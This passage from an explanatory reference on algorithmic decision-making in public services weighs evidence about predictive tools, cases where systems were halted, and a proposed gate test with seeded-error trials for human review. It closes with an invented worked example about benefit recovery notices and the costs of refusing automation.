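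- **Limits to prediction.** A simple model with two facts about each defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137.
- **Unequal errors.** If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both will wrongly flag one group more often.
- **Contestability.** Proper explanations and appeals use up much of the labour that the software was supposed to save.
- **Gaming.** People change their behaviour to suit the measure, for instance by filling a CV with words from the job advertisement.

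Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so a developer has to show that its system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. In the abstract of the version they published in 2024, they drop that phrase and argue that the systems fail on their own terms. They base both versions on an assessment of eight systems for seven flaws. The evidence was only partial or circumstantial in more than half of the 56 combinations, including all seven for one life insurance tool. They blame developers' secrecy for much of this. A developer shouldn't benefit from secrecy, but a flaw in a similar product is still weaker evidence than a flaw in the product itself.

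A system can have several of these flaws and still improve on what came before. The Allegheny score is one of the eight, yet in Grimon and Mills's trial, children came to less harm when teams could consult a similar score. Wang and colleagues say their argument is weaker for systems that fit their definition less closely, such as those where a person treats the score as one factor among several. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving a prediction to a well-informed team, but not for basing the decision on the prediction alone.

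Economists have made a stronger claim for algorithms. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) compared the benefits of algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education with their net cost to the government. In each area the ratio was infinite because the algorithm paid for itself. They call for more development and careful evaluation, but do not conclude that governments should expand these particular uses. Green wants something similar, though he expects worse results from the evaluations than they do.

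Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, objects to comparing a real system with an ideal alternative. He argues that the unreliability of AI is not enough reason to add human oversight, because the person overseeing it might make the result worse. Green would agree. The objection is stronger against Wang and colleagues, who spend most of their paper on the faults of prediction, though they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harm.

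Alternatives to individual prediction include published categories, such as helping every household below a set income, and partial lotteries, which choose at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Simple categories can work well. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues that compares predicting which individuals need aid with directing aid to whole groups. In the model, prediction did better only when inequality between groups was low and the budget was high.

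### Who can say no

An engineer may be the first to notice that a review step cannot work. Under the 1999 code of ethics of two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, software engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. But most software engineers need no licence, so breaking the code rarely threatens their career, while refusing an assignment might. An engineer at the benefits agency could at least write down that the design gives reviewers 54 seconds per notice, so that managers can't later say they didn't know.

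Buyers have more power, at least until they sign a contract. Epic claimed an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis tool, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Outside researchers later measured 0.63, and after the news coverage Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version. A hospital could have discovered the problem before buying the tool by running it on its own past patients. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions for this stage about whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data are suitable. Wang and colleagues offer 27 more questions.

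Some buyers may not want to know whether a tool works. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes a hiring tool that gave the same video interview a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. As far as he knows, no supplier of such tools has let outsiders check whether the tools predict job performance, though many commission audits for bias. He suspects that employers don't mind, because ordinary interviews don't work well either, and the software is cheap and helps in court.

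Agency heads can stop a system that is already running. In the United States, the OMB memorandum requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its minimum practices, unless the chief AI officer has waived them. The duty to stop falls on the people who chose the system, and they may find it hard to admit a mistake.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin and consult the regulator if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The regulator can then forbid the plan. However, the organisation makes the first judgement about how much risk remains, so one that believes its human reviewers will catch the system's errors has no reason to consult the regulator.

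Courts usually intervene only after harm has occurred. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that a welfare surveillance system violated human rights, and drivers have won cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, over automated dismissal. According to the author's response in AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), European courts have become more critical of nominal human involvement, but nobody had yet used Article 22 successfully in the UK. A British agency therefore had little reason to fear that a court would reject its review step.

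### Systems that organisations stopped

The clearest documented case of a government halting decisions because no person had considered them properly comes from Australia. Jobseekers there can lose their payments if they repeatedly miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Until 2022, an official who found that a jobseeker had persistently failed to meet them without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling.

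Nobody changed the software to match the new law. Information Age reports that the software still cancelled benefits as soon as an officer recorded a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost payments this way and that the cancellations were unlawful. An official checked in each case whether the jobseeker had an excuse, but nobody took the further step that the law required, and the agencies' quality checks did not detect the omission.

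The head of the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024. The Ombudsman criticised the significant delay between the discovery of the error and the pause. Another 45 people lost payments automatically afterwards under a related section of the law. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) says the department has paused all reductions and cancellations for missed obligations and will not resume them until it can clearly show that the process complies with the law, which Green would have required before the first cancellation.

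Other organisations stopped for different reasons. Oregon dropped a child protection tool after reports of racial bias in Allegheny County's tool. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV screener. American transplant officials rejected a proposal to allocate kidneys by how many years of life a patient would gain. One reason was that patients would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed younger, which would have weakened their incentive to look after their kidneys.

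Wang and colleagues observe that many systems were shut down after researchers or journalists revealed how they performed. Narayanan thinks companies and governments have generally been willing to fix or drop an algorithm when the problem was plain discrimination, but only under public scrutiny or the threat of legal action. He finds far fewer good outcomes when the problem was a lack of explanation or appeal. Outsiders can sometimes test an algorithm's outputs for bias, but they cannot see how long a reviewer had the file open.

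These cases probably overstate the role of scandal. An organisation that rejects a system at the design stage has nothing to withdraw and seldom makes the news, so public records can't show how often this happens.

### A gate test

The following test is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. It asks five questions about a proposed system:

1. What does the output change for the person affected?
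2. Can the organisation undo that, and how soon?
3. Who can stop it beforehand?
4. How much time and what information will that person have?
5. What did a trial with seeded errors show?

If a mistake would do little harm, or the organisation can undo it quickly, the organisation should usually choose declared automation, where the law allows it. If a mistake would be serious and slow to undo, somebody must be able to stop it before it takes effect, and reviewers in the trial must reach a target the organisation set in advance. If they reach it, the organisation can build the system. If they miss it because of a problem the organisation can fix, it should redesign the process and repeat the trial. If it can't fix the problem, it should refuse to build the system.

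An agency can answer the first four questions with only a plan. The trial needs a prototype, which the agency can run on closed cases, but by then it has spent money and will want to continue. It should therefore record the target before development starts, have someone who doesn't run the project decide whether to continue, and sign a contract that lets it withdraw if the trial fails.

For the benefits agency's recovery notices, the answers might look like this. The redesign and its results are invented.

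| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| **What it changes** | Starts deductions from 2,000 people's benefits a day | Starts deductions for the 180 largest mismatches a day |
| **Undoing it** | A refund, months later | The same, but deductions start four weeks after the notice |
| **Who can stop it** | A reviewer, but the software drafts a rejected notice again the next night | A reviewer, whose rejection closes the case |
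| **Time and information** | 54 seconds; the score, the sum and the draft | Ten minutes; both sets of wage records and a telephone |
| **Seeded errors caught** | 18 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| **Outcome** | Redesign | Build |

Catching 50 out of 60 errors meets the agency's target, even allowing for chance. The agency also requires that reviewers wrongly change no more than 2 per cent of correct notices. To check this, it could mix 150 correct notices into the reviewers' work. If reviewers changed none of them, the true rate would probably be below 2 per cent, by the rule of thumb that when there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

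The agency can declare the $30 payments automated, but it should refuse to let software make fraud findings, because fraud depends on intent. The software could still flag cases for an investigator who hears the claimant's side. If the agency has no investigators, it should not make fraud findings.

Declared automation would be a poor choice for the recovery notices even where the law permitted it, because the four-week wait would not help claimants who do not open the letter.

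The test covers only the review step, so a system built on a bad rule, like Michigan's, could still pass it. The agency has to settle whether its rule is lawful and sensible before it asks whether people can check the results.

### What refusal costs

Refusing to build a system leaves the old process in place, and that process may be worse. Suppose five staff working without the software send 180 recovery notices a day, and 8 per cent of the notices are wrong.

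| | Wrong notices a day | Correct notices a day |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff without the software** | 14 | 166 |
| **Original design** | 70 | 1,881 |
| **Redesign** | 1 | 174 |

The original design makes fewer mistakes per notice than the staff, but it harms five times as many people because it sends so many more notices. It also finds about 11 times as many real overpayments. Officials should admit that refusing it leaves this money uncollected, and if they accept it, they should say how many correct notices justify one wrongful deduction. The figures for the redesign are based on the assumptions that a check for duplicated wages has removed 40 of the 100 daily errors and that the rest are spread evenly across the notices. On those assumptions, claimants would be worse off if the organisation refused every version of the software than if it used the redesign.

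The redesign still leaves nearly 1,800 mismatches a day that nobody pursues. The agency could send those claimants an automatic letter asking them to check the figures, but a person would have to handle every dispute, so the backlog would mostly shift to the replies. Hiring more reviewers is the more obvious answer. If a reviewer costs $400 a day and handles 36 notices, each proper review costs about $11, so the agency could profitably review any overpayment much larger than that. It may still be unable to hire if, for example, the recovered money goes to the treasury while wages come out of its own budget. That is a reason to change the budget, and Green notes that an agency that turns down an algorithm can still make other changes.

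Some suppliers and engineers argue that refusal is pointless because a competitor will take the contract. This argument is weak for the benefits agency, since nobody else can send its notices. It is stronger for a software company, whose replacement might build something worse. The company might achieve more by offering a design that passes the test and refusing only if the buyer rejects it. If it gives its reasons in writing, the next supplier and any later inquiry can read them. But one company's refusal will often change nothing, which is an argument for having the buyer or the regulator apply the test to every supplier.

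The standard may also be stricter than the one people face. No court tested the Harris County magistrates with seeded cases before letting them set bail, although they often disagreed with one another on similar cases. A stricter standard for software is partly justified, because one fault can affect every claimant on the same night. Wang and colleagues add that a decision should require stronger justification when it imposes a burden and the person cannot go elsewhere, and both are true of a benefits agency. These reasons support testing software before launch, but they don't justify leaving staff untested.

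The agency can answer much of this objection by testing staff who work without the software on the same seeded cases. If those staff do worse than the reviewers who use it, refusal would protect fewer claimants than it appears to, and the agency's existing process also needs attention.
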